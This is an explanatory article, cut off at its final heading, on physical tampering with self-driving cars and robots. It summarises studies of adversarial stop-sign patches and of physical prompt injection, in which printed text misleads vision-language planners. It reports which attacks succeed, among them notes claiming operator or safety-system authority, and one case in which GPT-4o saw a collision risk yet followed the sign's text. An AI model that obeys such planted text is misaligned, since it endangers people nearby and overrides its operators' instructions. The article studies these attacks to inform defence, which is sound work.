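# Deterrence and engineering as defences against physical tampering with robots and self-driving vehicles

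## What counts as tampering, and what are the ways of stopping it?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world, as in a self-driving car, delivery robot or drone. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in such machines, describes a closed loop of perception, reasoning and action, in which the machine keeps responding to surroundings that its own movements change. The loop starts with whatever is in front of the sensors, and much of that is in public places where anyone can reach it. Cheap tampering is interference with the machine, or with what it senses, that needs little money, skill or access. Examples include putting stickers on a road sign and leaving a traffic cone in front of a robotaxi.

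The American robotaxi company Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. They gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

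### From the camera to the brakes

A driverless car is travelling at 30 miles an hour towards a stop sign on which someone has stuck a printed pattern. If the pattern is designed to make a vision system misread or miss the sign, researchers call it an adversarial patch. A whole printed sign made for the same purpose is an adversarial sign. Whether the car stops depends on what happens at each stage from the camera through sign recognition and planning to the brakes.

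Self-driving vehicles use several kinds of sensor at once. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, measures the three-dimensional shape of the street, radar tracks speed, and cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. A sticker doesn't change a sign's shape or position, so it is the cameras that it deceives. Bad light can make the problem worse. In simulations reported in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which combined an altered stop sign with severe sun glare, even a small change in the sun's height had a large effect on perception.

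Recognition software then searches each camera frame for objects and labels them. An adversarial patch interferes at this stage by making the software more likely to mislabel an object or miss it. An error in a single frame has little effect, because a tracking program links the labels from successive frames and can keep track of a sign that is missed in a few of them. The planner uses the tracked sign to work out a path and speed that bring the vehicle to a halt at the stop line, and the controller turns that plan into braking.

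Whether a recognition error affects a car's driving depends on when the error happens. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this with stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They filmed altered signs on a real road, measured how often recognition programs found them at each distance, and used those rates in a simulation of a car. At 30 miles an hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One pattern cut recognition from 80% of frames to 38% at 20 to 25 metres. At 15 to 20 metres, however, the software still found the sign in 90% of frames, so it was already tracking the sign before the car had to brake. None of the published patterns they tried made the car cross the stop line at ordinary city speeds. When they designed patterns with the braking distance in mind, violations became common.

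Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models already on sale with sign-reading cameras. They found that such systems commonly store a sign and its location once they have recognised it, and keep it until the car has passed. A pattern meant to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas one meant to plant a false sign need succeed only once. Suppose the car gets ten independent chances and the pattern fools it nine times in ten. The pattern would then hide a real sign on about 35% of approaches, while an equally effective false sign would almost never fail. A hidden stop sign can send a car into a junction, while a false one can make it brake hard for no reason.

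Waymo also maps the stop signs in a new area before its cars operate there, so a car may have a record of a sign that its cameras miss. The map gives less protection against a false sign, because road crews put up temporary stop signs and the car has to obey those too. Finally, a separate onboard program checks every path that the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and intervenes if the path breaks them. It can catch a missed stop sign only if it has evidence, from the map or elsewhere, that the sign exists.

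### Kinds of tampering

The altered stop sign is a change to the scene, as are false lane markings and text placed where a camera will read it. In each case the sensors work properly, but someone has falsified the scene they record. Text matters more than it used to because some machines now run partly on vision-language models, which interpret images and words together. Physical prompt injection is text placed in the scene that such a machine treats as an instruction. Waymo uses a vision-language model to help its cars with unusual situations, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. It treats the model's output as hints and considers such models too slow for real-time control, which should limit the effect of planted text. A robot controlled directly by such a model has fewer checks between the text and its motors.

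Disturbing a sensor means obscuring its view with bright light, paint or a covering, without changing the scene itself. Waymo (2026) describes cameras that clean themselves, with lidar and radar as backup where a camera's view is limited. The company presents the cleaning as a defence against bad weather and road grime, but paint is harder to remove. Obscuring one camera may have little effect, since the Jaguars in Waymo's fleet carry 29. Obscuring several deprives the car of the sensors that read signs, and lidar cannot fully replace them.

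People can also obstruct or damage the machine itself. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* describes a man who police believe has egged Waymo's cars at least 30 times since the company opened its Denver service in September 2026. He has reportedly also blocked them with his own Toyota and with traffic cones. Elsewhere, people have smashed the company's cars and set them on fire. The categories can overlap, since an egg that lands on a lens also disturbs a sensor.

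Remote hacking is a separate problem from tampering. A hacker gets into the machine's software, or into the networks behind it, such as the channel that delivers updates, and can do this from another country. A tamperer leaves the software alone and instead shows the machine a false scene, obscures its view or blocks its road, and must have been there in person. Feng and colleagues trace how both can lead to physical harm. Compromised software can change how a machine moves, and a deceived sensor can mislead software that is sound. The two problems need largely different defences, since encryption, for example, does not stop a sticker from deceiving a sensor.

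What counts as successful tampering depends on the person's motive. Someone who wants a crash has to cause an error that gets past the tracker, the map and the check on the planned path, and that lasts until it is too late to brake. Stopping the machine is much easier, because designers give it a safe fallback: when it detects that its inputs may be unreliable, it usually slows, stops or calls a remote human. This helps prevent crashes, but it also gives the person with the cone the result they wanted. People who tamper for amusement or protest may need even less, since egging a car can serve their purpose whether or not it stops. Stumpf gives no motive for the man in Denver.

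### Four responses

Deterrence prevents an act through fear of punishment, and it depends on how certain, severe and quick the punishment seems to the person tempted. It influences that person before they tamper, for example before they apply a sticker. It has little effect on someone who expects nobody to notice or who does not think of the act as a crime.

Detection here means finding out that tampering has happened and who did it, through patrols, reports from the public or the machine's own cameras. It can allow the damage to be repaired before the next machine comes past. For example, a road crew that learns of an altered stop sign at noon can replace it before the evening traffic. Detection also supports deterrence, which depends on the certainty of being caught. Robotaxis are well equipped to record anyone who comes close, and the Denver police have photographs and video of their suspect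 and have identified the car he drove. Someone who alters a sign is harder to trace, because they may have left hours before any robotaxi arrived.

Situational crime prevention is criminologists' term for changing the setting so that an act takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. For the stop sign, this means changing the scene before any camera records it. A road authority might mount signs out of easy reach or choose a surface that stickers do not hold to. A robotaxi company could keep idle cars behind a fence, but it does not own the signs, lane markings or street lighting, so much of this work falls to cities and highway departments.

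Hardening is engineering the machine so that tampering fails or does less harm. It applies at every stage from the sensors onwards, through measures such as camera washers, a second type of sensor, a stored map, an independent check on the planned path and backup brakes. Unlike a criminal penalty, it also works when nobody meant any harm. Engineers have traditionally separated safety, which concerns random faults, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. Feng and colleagues argue that the two converge in embodied AI, because an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same failure of perception. Designing a car to cope with glare, dirt and faded paint therefore also gives it some resistance to tampering. How much is uncertain, since an attacker can look for a pattern that dirt would never produce.

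### The dispute over who should carry the burden

Those who would rely mainly on the law argue that such acts are already crimes and that they are rare, just as few people deface road signs to mislead human drivers. The safety record gives them some support. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which would be unlikely if strangers were often causing serious collisions. But this figure covers only crashes, so it leaves out cases where somebody stops a car in the road and nobody is hurt.

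It is also unclear whether every simple trick is a crime. In the Denver case, a spokesperson for the district attorney's office said the office did not believe the man had committed one, because the eggs did no damage. Waymo disagrees, because it has had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. Stumpf writes that officials were still investigating as of early December 2026.

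The opposing argument is that the cars in a fleet run the same software, so they can have a shared flaw that makes one trick work on all of them. Human drivers differ from one another, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. On this view, a company cannot rely on the goodwill of every passing stranger to keep thousands of vehicles safe. Waymo's recalls give an idea of how many vehicles a single fault can affect, although none of them involved tampering. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone, according to NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator. In November it recalled all 4,488 vehicles twice, once because cars were again entering closed freeway lanes and once because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. DiMauro (2026) reported in October, in *Waymo plans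 to quintuple its fleet*, that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. If it does, more vehicles will be exposed to any shared flaw.

Copying has limits that this argument can leave out. Every car has the software, but somebody still has to alter each sign, so knowledge of a trick spreads faster than its use. A flaw shared within one fleet also may not affect another maker's cars. Results vary widely. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that 28 of the 30 combinations they tried on commercial cars had no effect, while the altered signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) fooled commercial systems in 97% of runs.

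Software can spread a repair through a fleet as well as a flaw. Waymo had corrected one of the two November faults with new software before it filed the recall notice. It still had no software fix for the closed-lane problem five months after the June recall, and it took its cars off the freeways instead.

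## How well do cheap tricks work on machines now in use?

### The sticker experiments of 2017 and 2018

An experiment with stickers first drew wide attention to altered stop signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign to make recognition software read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The software misread the sign in every photograph, taken from a range of distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the frames of a video filmed from a car driving towards a junction. Against a second program, stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

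In *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2017) quoted the 100% figure from an early version of the paper and told his readers that stickers could confuse the sign-reading software of self-driving cars. One reader replied the same day that the researchers had fooled only a classifier "that they themselves built".

Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers, programs that take a picture already cropped to a single sign and pick one label from a fixed list. The classifiers labelled 91% and 95.7% of ordinary test images correctly. The researchers designed the stickers using full knowledge of the programs' internal workings, and they argued that an attacker could come close to such knowledge by reverse engineering a vehicle. A classifier is only one part of the system that connects a car's camera to its brakes. The car also needs a detector,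 which finds and labels objects in a full street scene, and the researchers did not test detectors in this experiment.

Other researchers were already disputing whether altered signs could fool a detector on a moving car. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate a car's view of a full-sized sign a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, the most effective pattern cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres it had almost no effect, as the detector found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones. The researchers argued that a pattern works only over a small range of distances, while an approaching car sees the sign from all of them. One weakness in their evidence is that the detector also missed most of the clean signs at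 1.5 metres.

Five months later, some of the same researchers reported contrary evidence in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They fooled two standard detectors, including with physical objects, but had to change the signs heavily. Eykholt and colleagues also extended their method to one of those detectors. Altered signs could therefore fool detectors as well as classifiers, but all of this software came from research laboratories, so how a car on sale would respond remained largely unknown.

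### A test of four cars on sale

Wang and colleagues studied commercial sign recognition and presented their work at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not disclose which four they tested, to protect the manufacturers. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

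Wang and colleagues chose three published methods for hiding a sign from recognition software, each of which had already worked on software other than the program it was designed on. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with those teams' advice. They made two patterns with each method, one for each of two publicly available detectors that stood in for the cars' secret software. They tested the six patterns on five pairings of car and sign, running each of the 30 combinations three times.

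They drove the cars at 5 mph on the roof of an empty parking structure, on sunny afternoons, towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

The two combinations that had any effect worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the car that could read both stop and speed limit signs. That car still read altered speed limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for tests of their patterns on unfamiliar research software.

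A pattern's laboratory results were also a poor guide to its effect on a car. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed against all four vehicles, even though its inventors had reported success against an unidentified commercial car. One of the two successful patterns came from the method with the lowest rate, 18.9%. An attacker without access to the car's software therefore can't easily tell in advance which pattern will succeed. Wang and colleagues write that nobody has a generally effective way to reverse-engineer these systems, which weakens the argument that Eykholt and colleagues made in 2017.

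The study recorded what appeared on the dashboard and did not test whether the car braked. In many cars with this feature, a human driver is also still watching the road. Three runs would usually miss an attack that works one time in ten. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every sale by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

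### Spatial memorization

How the cars store signs may partly explain the failures. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software would have dropped it after about three seconds.

The researchers call this design spatial memorization. The software can store a sign after a second or less in view, and it keeps the record until the car passes the sign, however long that takes. A stop sign stays on the dashboard until the car passes it, while a new speed limit appears only as the car passes the sign, because the limit begins to apply there.

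| Car | Patterns that hid the stop sign | Patterns that hid the 25 mph sign | Still stored a sign after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 | Does not read this sign | No |
| 2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Does not read this sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Does not read this sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Researchers had usually measured an attack by averaging its success over all the video frames recorded as the car approached, without accounting for the car's storage of signs it had recognised. Wang and colleagues show in their conference slides how misleading this average can be. A pattern that always works in one half of the approach and never works in the other has an average success of 50%. If the pattern is meant to hide a sign, the car recognises and stores the sign in the half where the pattern fails, then displays it, so the attack succeeds 0% of the time. If the pattern is meant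 to fake a sign, the car stores the false sign in the half where the pattern works, so the attack succeeds 100% of the time.

Their system-level measure generalises this example. Let *d* be the distance from which the car can recognise a sign, *v* its speed and *t* the time it needs to store one. The approach then contains *m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*) stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack succeeds with probability *f*₁ on the first stretch, *f*₂ on the next and so on, then:

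- chance of hiding a real sign = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ
- chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

An attacker with a 50% chance of success on each of three stretches hides a real sign 12.5% of the time and fakes one 87.5% of the time. With five stretches, the figures are about 3% and 97%.

When the researchers applied the measure to printed patterns, the success rates were lower than those published. Even with full access to the software, the method of Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, and in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. Its system-level success rate was 6.6%. Another of the three methods, tested on detectors that its designers had not used, succeeded 12.4% of the time at hiding and 64.2% at faking.

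The formulas multiply the probabilities as if each stretch were an independent trial. In practice, a pattern that fools the software at 20 metres will often fool it at 18 metres too, so hiding is somewhat easier than the product suggests and faking is somewhat harder. The 6.67% may also understate the risk at normal speeds, because the slow rooftop runs gave the cars many more chances to recognise each sign than they would have on a city street. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than four seconds at 30 mph.

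Storage also cannot explain all the failures. No pattern fooled Car 1, which did not store signs, and Car 2, which did, was the only car that two patterns fooled. Wang and colleagues call storage one possible major factor and leave the other causes open. The cars were not relying on maps, since no map could have included temporary signs on a rooftop.

The biggest gap is that they tried only hidden signs on the four real cars, and not false signs, which they calculated are the easier trick.

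### Physical prompt injection

An attacker can use plain text instead of a pattern against a machine that runs on a vision-language model. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* on three tasks and then on a small robotic vehicle. In the first task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, and the attacker wanted it to choose the crowded one. In the second, a driving program had to choose a manoeuvre based on street photographs, some of which showed people crossing the road. In the third, a drone's tracking program had to find a police car, and the attacker wanted it to pick a civilian one.

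The researchers ran each task on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. An automated search chose the wording and colours of a sign using one set of images, and the researchers then measured its effect on images the search had not used. They inserted the sign into the images by computer for these three tasks and printed it on paper for the robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked the robotic vehicle's way, so the correct command was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the command to proceed. The table gives the share of trials in which the model produced the answer the attacker wanted.

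| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Object tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the columns without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made few such mistakes without a sign but was easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading of text. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read can make it more vulnerable unless it also gets better at judging which text to follow.

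In one trial, GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that moving forward could cause a collision, but it then cited the sign's text as a reason to think the way was safe and gave the command to proceed.

The robotic vehicle results come from photographs taken with the vehicle's camera, so they measure wrong commands rather than collisions. Burbano and colleagues tested the physical result of a decision only in a flight simulator. The simulated drone landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but when there was one, it landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs.

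Printing such a sign is cheap, but designing this one took some work. In the tests, the attacker knew the machine's task and the operator's standing instructions to the model, and could send the model test images beforehand. Results were weaker without that preparation. In the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain lettering misled GPT-4o in 25.5% of trials, while signs whose appearance had also been optimised misled it in 72.8%. Abstract patterns did worse than words. With another model, a patch of this kind covering 5.5% of the image misled the landing program 10% of the time, and one covering 64% did so 40% of the time.

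*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows less. The attacker has public facts such as the system's name, but does not know what the user has asked the machine to do and cannot send it test queries. The researchers tested printed text in simulated streets and buildings against ten models that had to answer questions, plan tasks or navigate. The attacks' success rate usually exceeded 70%, but never rose above 35% against Claude 3.5 Haiku.

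They then tested six of the models on a real ground vehicle, which sent its camera images to a server where the model chose the next movement. Success in this navigation task ranged from 80% to 98% and depended heavily on how clearly the text appeared to the camera. At one metre the text succeeded in 81% to 99% of trials, depending on the model, but at five metres it succeeded in only 5% to 36%. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the range was 3% to 31%. A car travelling at 30 mph covers five metres in less than 0.4 seconds, so text of this size would come into range too late to affect it much. A slow delivery robot would have far longer to read it. Larger text would work from further away, but passers-by would also notice it more easily.

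Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a chosen word appeared in the model's output, so a reply that mentioned the word while refusing the instruction would also count as a success. All ten models belong to the 2024 generation, so the rates may not hold for their replacements.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) reported much lower rates for robot arms. Three models had to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets while the table held either one of 20 misleading paper notes or, as a control, a harmless greeting. The study ran 5,670 trials, using three arrangements of the table, three wordings of the operator's command and ten repeats of each combination. The notes produced the attacker's intended action in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash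 and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, while the greeting never produced it.

These averages combine notes with very different success rates. Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked. Those that claimed the authority of an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the command was worded, but in no more than about 13% with Qwen. More detailed commands did not protect the robot. When the operator spelled out the sorting rule, the notes' overall success rate with Gemini rose to 41.2%, from 21.3% with the simplest command, partly because the command now stated a rule that some notes could replace.

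In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its written explanation. The success rate is therefore roughly the share of trials in which the model mentioned the note, multiplied by the share of those in which it complied. For GPT-4o that is 35.1% × 76.7%, or about 27%. For Qwen it is 24.2% × 20.7%, or about 5%. Qwen mentioned the notes somewhat less often, but its rate was lower mainly because it usually did not follow the notes it mentioned. This suggests that a model can read text in its surroundings without treating all of it as instructions.

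Samarakoon and colleagues wrote their notes as ordinary sentences and did not optimise them by computer, so their figures may be closer to what a casual vandal could achieve. They used still photographs of a real workspace and did not move a robot arm. A moving robot might take a new picture and correct its mistake, or it might drop the object first.

None of these three studies tested a robot in commercial service. The landing planner, driving program and tracker were research systems, the vehicles were experimental platforms, and the arm planners only answered questions about photographs. Most of the language models inside them were commercial products, which gives some reason for concern about any company that connects one directly to motors. But the results do not show that the same tricks would work on Waymo's robotaxis, which use such a model only for hints.

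### Malicious use outside the laboratory

Success in a test does not show that anyone is using these methods to cause harm. In the studies of commercial cars, drones, ground vehicles and robot arms, the researchers did all the tampering themselves, and they describe no case in which somebody used an adversarial sign or injected text against a machine in public service. Burbano and colleagues mention online videos of autonomous vehicles that have trouble interpreting road workers' directions, but those workers were trying to help the vehicles.

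A lack of known cases is weak evidence that malicious use has never happened, because such a case would be hard to confirm. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like graffiti that people would ignore. An investigator would need the altered sign, the vehicle's record of what its software recognised, and some reason to believe that whoever altered the sign meant to deceive a machine. A company may hold that record but have no reason to examine it if nobody was hurt. Outsiders also lack information about which cars are vulnerable. Wang and colleagues told the maker of Car 2 about the flaw but agreed to keep the model's name secret, and their paper does not report whether the company has fixed it.

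There is also a reason to expect few cases so far. In the comments on Schneier's 2017 post, one reader doubted that teenagers would bother to design a special pattern when they could swap road signs by hand or drop things from bridges. The eggs and traffic cones in Denver fit that prediction. Another reader replied that nobody would need to design anything, because with millions of cars reading thousands of signs a day, a splash of paint would eventually fool one by accident, and other people could copy it.

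Attacks that use text are even easier to copy. It took researchers with specialist software to produce the two patterns that fooled Car 2, and those patterns worked on one type of sign. The notes that misled GPT-4o and Gemini were short English sentences that anyone who heard about them could write on paper.

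## Human drivers can be misled too, so what does sign vandalism show?

Many of the simplest ways to mislead a self-driving car would also mislead a person. Anyone with a wrench can take down a stop sign, and a driver who doesn't know the junction may then go straight through it. The argument from parity is that human drivers already face this danger and few people exploit it, so self-driving cars need no special protection.

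The popular form of this argument is an xkcd web comic, *Self-Driving Issues* (2018). One character worries that people could make self-driving cars crash by painting false lines on a road or dropping a cutout of a pedestrian onto a highway. She then realises that both tricks would also work on human drivers and asks what is stopping people now, and a friend guesses that most people aren't murderers.

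Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made the argument more carefully in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They were criticising research on changes to images too slight for a person to notice, which other researchers often justified with the example of an altered stop sign. They pointed out that someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle because there is no longer a sign for the car to see.

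Gilmer and colleagues added that designers have to deal with missing or misleading signs anyway. Wind blows signs down, some junctions that should have a stop sign lack one, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Detection software misses some ordinary signs. A car that handles all this safely should also be able to handle an altered sign. A reader of Schneier's 2017 post had already argued that every driver, human or computer, has to cope without crashing when somebody has removed a sign.

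The comic's version of the argument relies on people's decency and would leave the car as it is, whereas Gilmer and colleagues rely on engineering, because the car must cope with a missing stop sign, whoever removed it. But they doubted the value of making sign-reading software resist tiny changes, especially if it then read ordinary signs less well.

### How often people damage signs, and why

According to an often repeated estimate, vandals damage one in ten American road signs each year. The estimate appears in the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Countermeasures for Sign Vandalism* (1986). InTrans' *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign* (2019), a page from Iowa State University's transport research institute, gives the same rate for Iowa. The manual warns that many highway agencies kept no records of vandalism. It also gives the figure once as the share of signs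 that vandals damage and once as the share that agencies have to replace.

Agencies that counted damaged signs found lower rates. In 1978, vandals damaged about 24,000 of the US Forest Service's 396,000 signs beyond repair, or 6%. A field study from about 2005 for North Carolina's transportation department (NCDOT) found that people damaged 1.3% of signs beyond repair each year, and natural causes another 0.9%. Inspections of standing signs may miss stolen ones, so the true rate could be higher. If the 1.3% rate held nationwide, people would still ruin more than three million signs a year, based on the manual's assumption that the country has 250 million.

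The national cost is even less certain. The manual gives estimates from $50 million to $2 billion a year. At its price of $75 a sign, replacing one sign in ten would cost almost $1.9 billion, close to the upper estimate, while $50 million would cover only about $2 for each sign replaced. InTrans gives $414.3 million, but Go! Magazine's *Taking the laughs out of sign vandalism* (2014) still used the $50 million figure nearly thirty years after the manual. A local figure is easier to interpret. In a 1990 survey, Iowa's counties put their own costs at more than $1.5 million a year.

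That survey appears in *Engineering Study for Reducing Sign Vandalism* (Harris, 1992), the final report of a ten-year project for Iowa's transportation department. Five counties recorded 3,653 incidents between 1983 and 1987. Stop signs were the most common target, with 710 incidents. Across all types of sign, vandals broke the sign in 38% of incidents, stole it in 34%, shot it in 11% and painted it in only 2%. This fits the prediction that people will choose the crude method. However, the counties were largely rural, and the Federal Highway Administration found that paint and stickers were more common in towns.

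Most of those responsible seem to be young. In 1985, 20% of 506 Iowa students said they had been in a group that took a sign, and 14% had been in a group that shot at one. In a later telephone survey of 194 college students, 22% of the men and 5% of the women admitted involvement in a theft. The main reason they gave was that they liked the sign's message and wanted the sign in their room. About a quarter mentioned peer pressure. None of the reasons Harris reports was a wish to cause a crash.

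The comic is probably right that most people aren't murderers. But a sizeable minority of young people will remove a safety device without meaning any harm, and this puts the next driver in as much danger as if they had meant it.

Little is known about how often sign vandalism causes crashes. In 1981 the National Safety Council, an American safety charity, asked the states how many fatal crashes they had attributed directly to it. Seven jurisdictions reported a total of 14 in five years, and the others that replied had no information. The manual lists 13 example crashes, which killed 21 people in total. A stop sign was stolen or missing in nine of them, and somebody had painted a sign in two. Non-fatal crashes must be more common, since one state reported more than 300 liability claims over the five years. Go! Magazine's statement that seven states average two deaths a year looks like a garbled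 version of the 1981 survey.

Even allowing for missing records, the known deaths are few compared with the millions of damaged signs. Light traffic may be part of the reason. InTrans estimates that about 80% of vandalised signs are on roads with little traffic, where a driver who misses a stop sign will often meet nobody. Robotaxis mostly operate in cities, where the same mistake is more dangerous.

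### The Florida stop-sign case

Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds drove into a junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, and a truck hit their car and killed them. Investigators found the stop sign lying on the ground nearby. Three friends aged 19 and 20 admitted stealing other signs in the area but denied touching this one. In 1997 a jury convicted them of manslaughter and grand theft. The judge sentenced each to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15.

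According to the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Miller v. State* (2001), no direct evidence connected the friends with the fallen sign, so prosecutors relied on circumstantial evidence. The other thefts all took place within five miles, and the friends had sometimes dropped a sign and left when a vehicle approached. The stop sign was missing a bolt, and somebody had partly unscrewed a warning sign nearby.

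The case depended on when the defendants had taken the signs. According to the trial evidence, the stop sign was still standing the day before the crash, but the defendants said they had taken the other signs several days earlier. A friend of theirs testified, "I believe they said the day before." The prosecutor twice told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain". She also encouraged jurors to judge a defendant's honesty by his eye movements, treating a deputy's remarks about body language as expert evidence.

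The appeal court called the case "extremely close", held that these errors had made the trial unfair, and ordered a new trial on the manslaughter charges. One of the three judges thought the evidence was too weak to go to a jury.

Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001 without a second trial, and the defendants did community service for the thefts. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, the friend had by then testified that he lied about the date because the prosecutor threatened him. She denied threatening him. Several people said they had seen the sign down days before the crash, and a witness at the original trial had watched a truck reverse towards it.

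The prosecution failed because it could not prove who had taken the sign down, even though the suspects had confessed to similar thefts and the sign was lying near the wreck. The appeal court let stand the jury's finding that the missing sign had caused the crash, because it treated causation as a question for the jury. If somebody had instead put a misleading pattern on a sign, prosecutors would also need to show that the car's software had misread it.

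The case showed potential thieves that punishment could be severe, but not that it was certain. Fifteen years in prison is a frightening penalty, and Go! Magazine was still using the story as a warning in 2014, mentioning the convictions but not their reversal. Yet anyone who followed the case to the end would learn that, despite three deaths and a long investigation, nobody had established who moved the sign or whether anyone had moved it on purpose. None of these accounts gives evidence that thefts fell afterwards.

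### Protecting the signs

Some highway agencies attach signs with nuts that are hard to grip with ordinary tools, or glue the bolts in place. Several told the Federal Highway Administration that special fasteners had ended theft, though the manual gives no counts to support this. Virginia's highway department considered glue one of its most effective measures. Crews can also drive anchor rods through a post to stop people from twisting it, mount signs seven feet up, or use plywood, which stays readable with more bullet holes than aluminium does.

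Transparent film protects the face of a sign. The city of El Monte, California, put this film on its signs, and when graffiti appeared on 12 of 300 signs, workers removed the paint with a strong solvent. Without the film, the solvent would have damaged the reflective surface that makes a sign visible at night.

A signpost strong enough to resist vandals can also kill a driver who runs off the road. Engineers developed breakaway posts for that reason, but Stidger (2004), in *Breakaway Signs and Vandalism*, reports that these posts are much more prone to vandalism. Sometimes an agency can instead make the sign less desirable to steal. The Transportation Research Board describes a Florida highway whose signs featured a hitch-hiking alligator in six colours. Thieves took so many that the state switched to plain black and white.

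Ownership labels on signs name the agency and usually the penalty, which makes it easier to prove that a sign found in someone's bedroom is stolen. A Michigan county added a reward offer to its labels. Staff believed vandalism had fallen, but they had no figures and nobody had claimed a reward.

Replacing a damaged sign quickly limits how long it can cause a crash. El Monte's crews could renew 27 stop signs a day by sticking a new face over the old one, compared with 15 when they replaced the whole sign. But an agency first has to know a sign needs attention. Before this programme, El Monte thought it had about 600 stop signs. A night-time inspection found 909, and nearly a third of them no longer reflected light properly.

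The largest measured fall in vandalism came from a combination of measures. Wisconsin recorded 8,556 cases on state highways in 1975. In 1976 it ran an education campaign, made it illegal to possess a road sign, and held an amnesty month in which people returned 2,500 signs. Cases fell by 57% to 3,661 that year, and averaged 2,738 a year from 1977 to 1982. Harris says the campaign followed many incidents, so 1975 may have been unusually bad and some of the fall might have happened anyway, but a single bad year would not explain why the numbers stayed low. Because the measures were all introduced in the same year, we can't tell how much of the change came from the new law.

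Iowa copied the campaign with less success. It sent posters and brochures to more than 200 school districts from 1987 to 1990, but Harris found no appreciable reduction in what vandalism cost the counties. The state then raised the maximum penalty for possessing a sign to a $1,000 fine and a year in jail. Officials believed the first prosecution under the new law was of an organisation that had about 40 stolen signs. Ownership labels were a key part of the evidence. The organisation could have faced $40,000 in possession penalties, but it agreed to a $2,000 fine and 200 hours of community service, and the judge later suspended the fine. Police told Harris they were reluctant to spend time on cases the courts would treat so lightly.

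### Where parity breaks down

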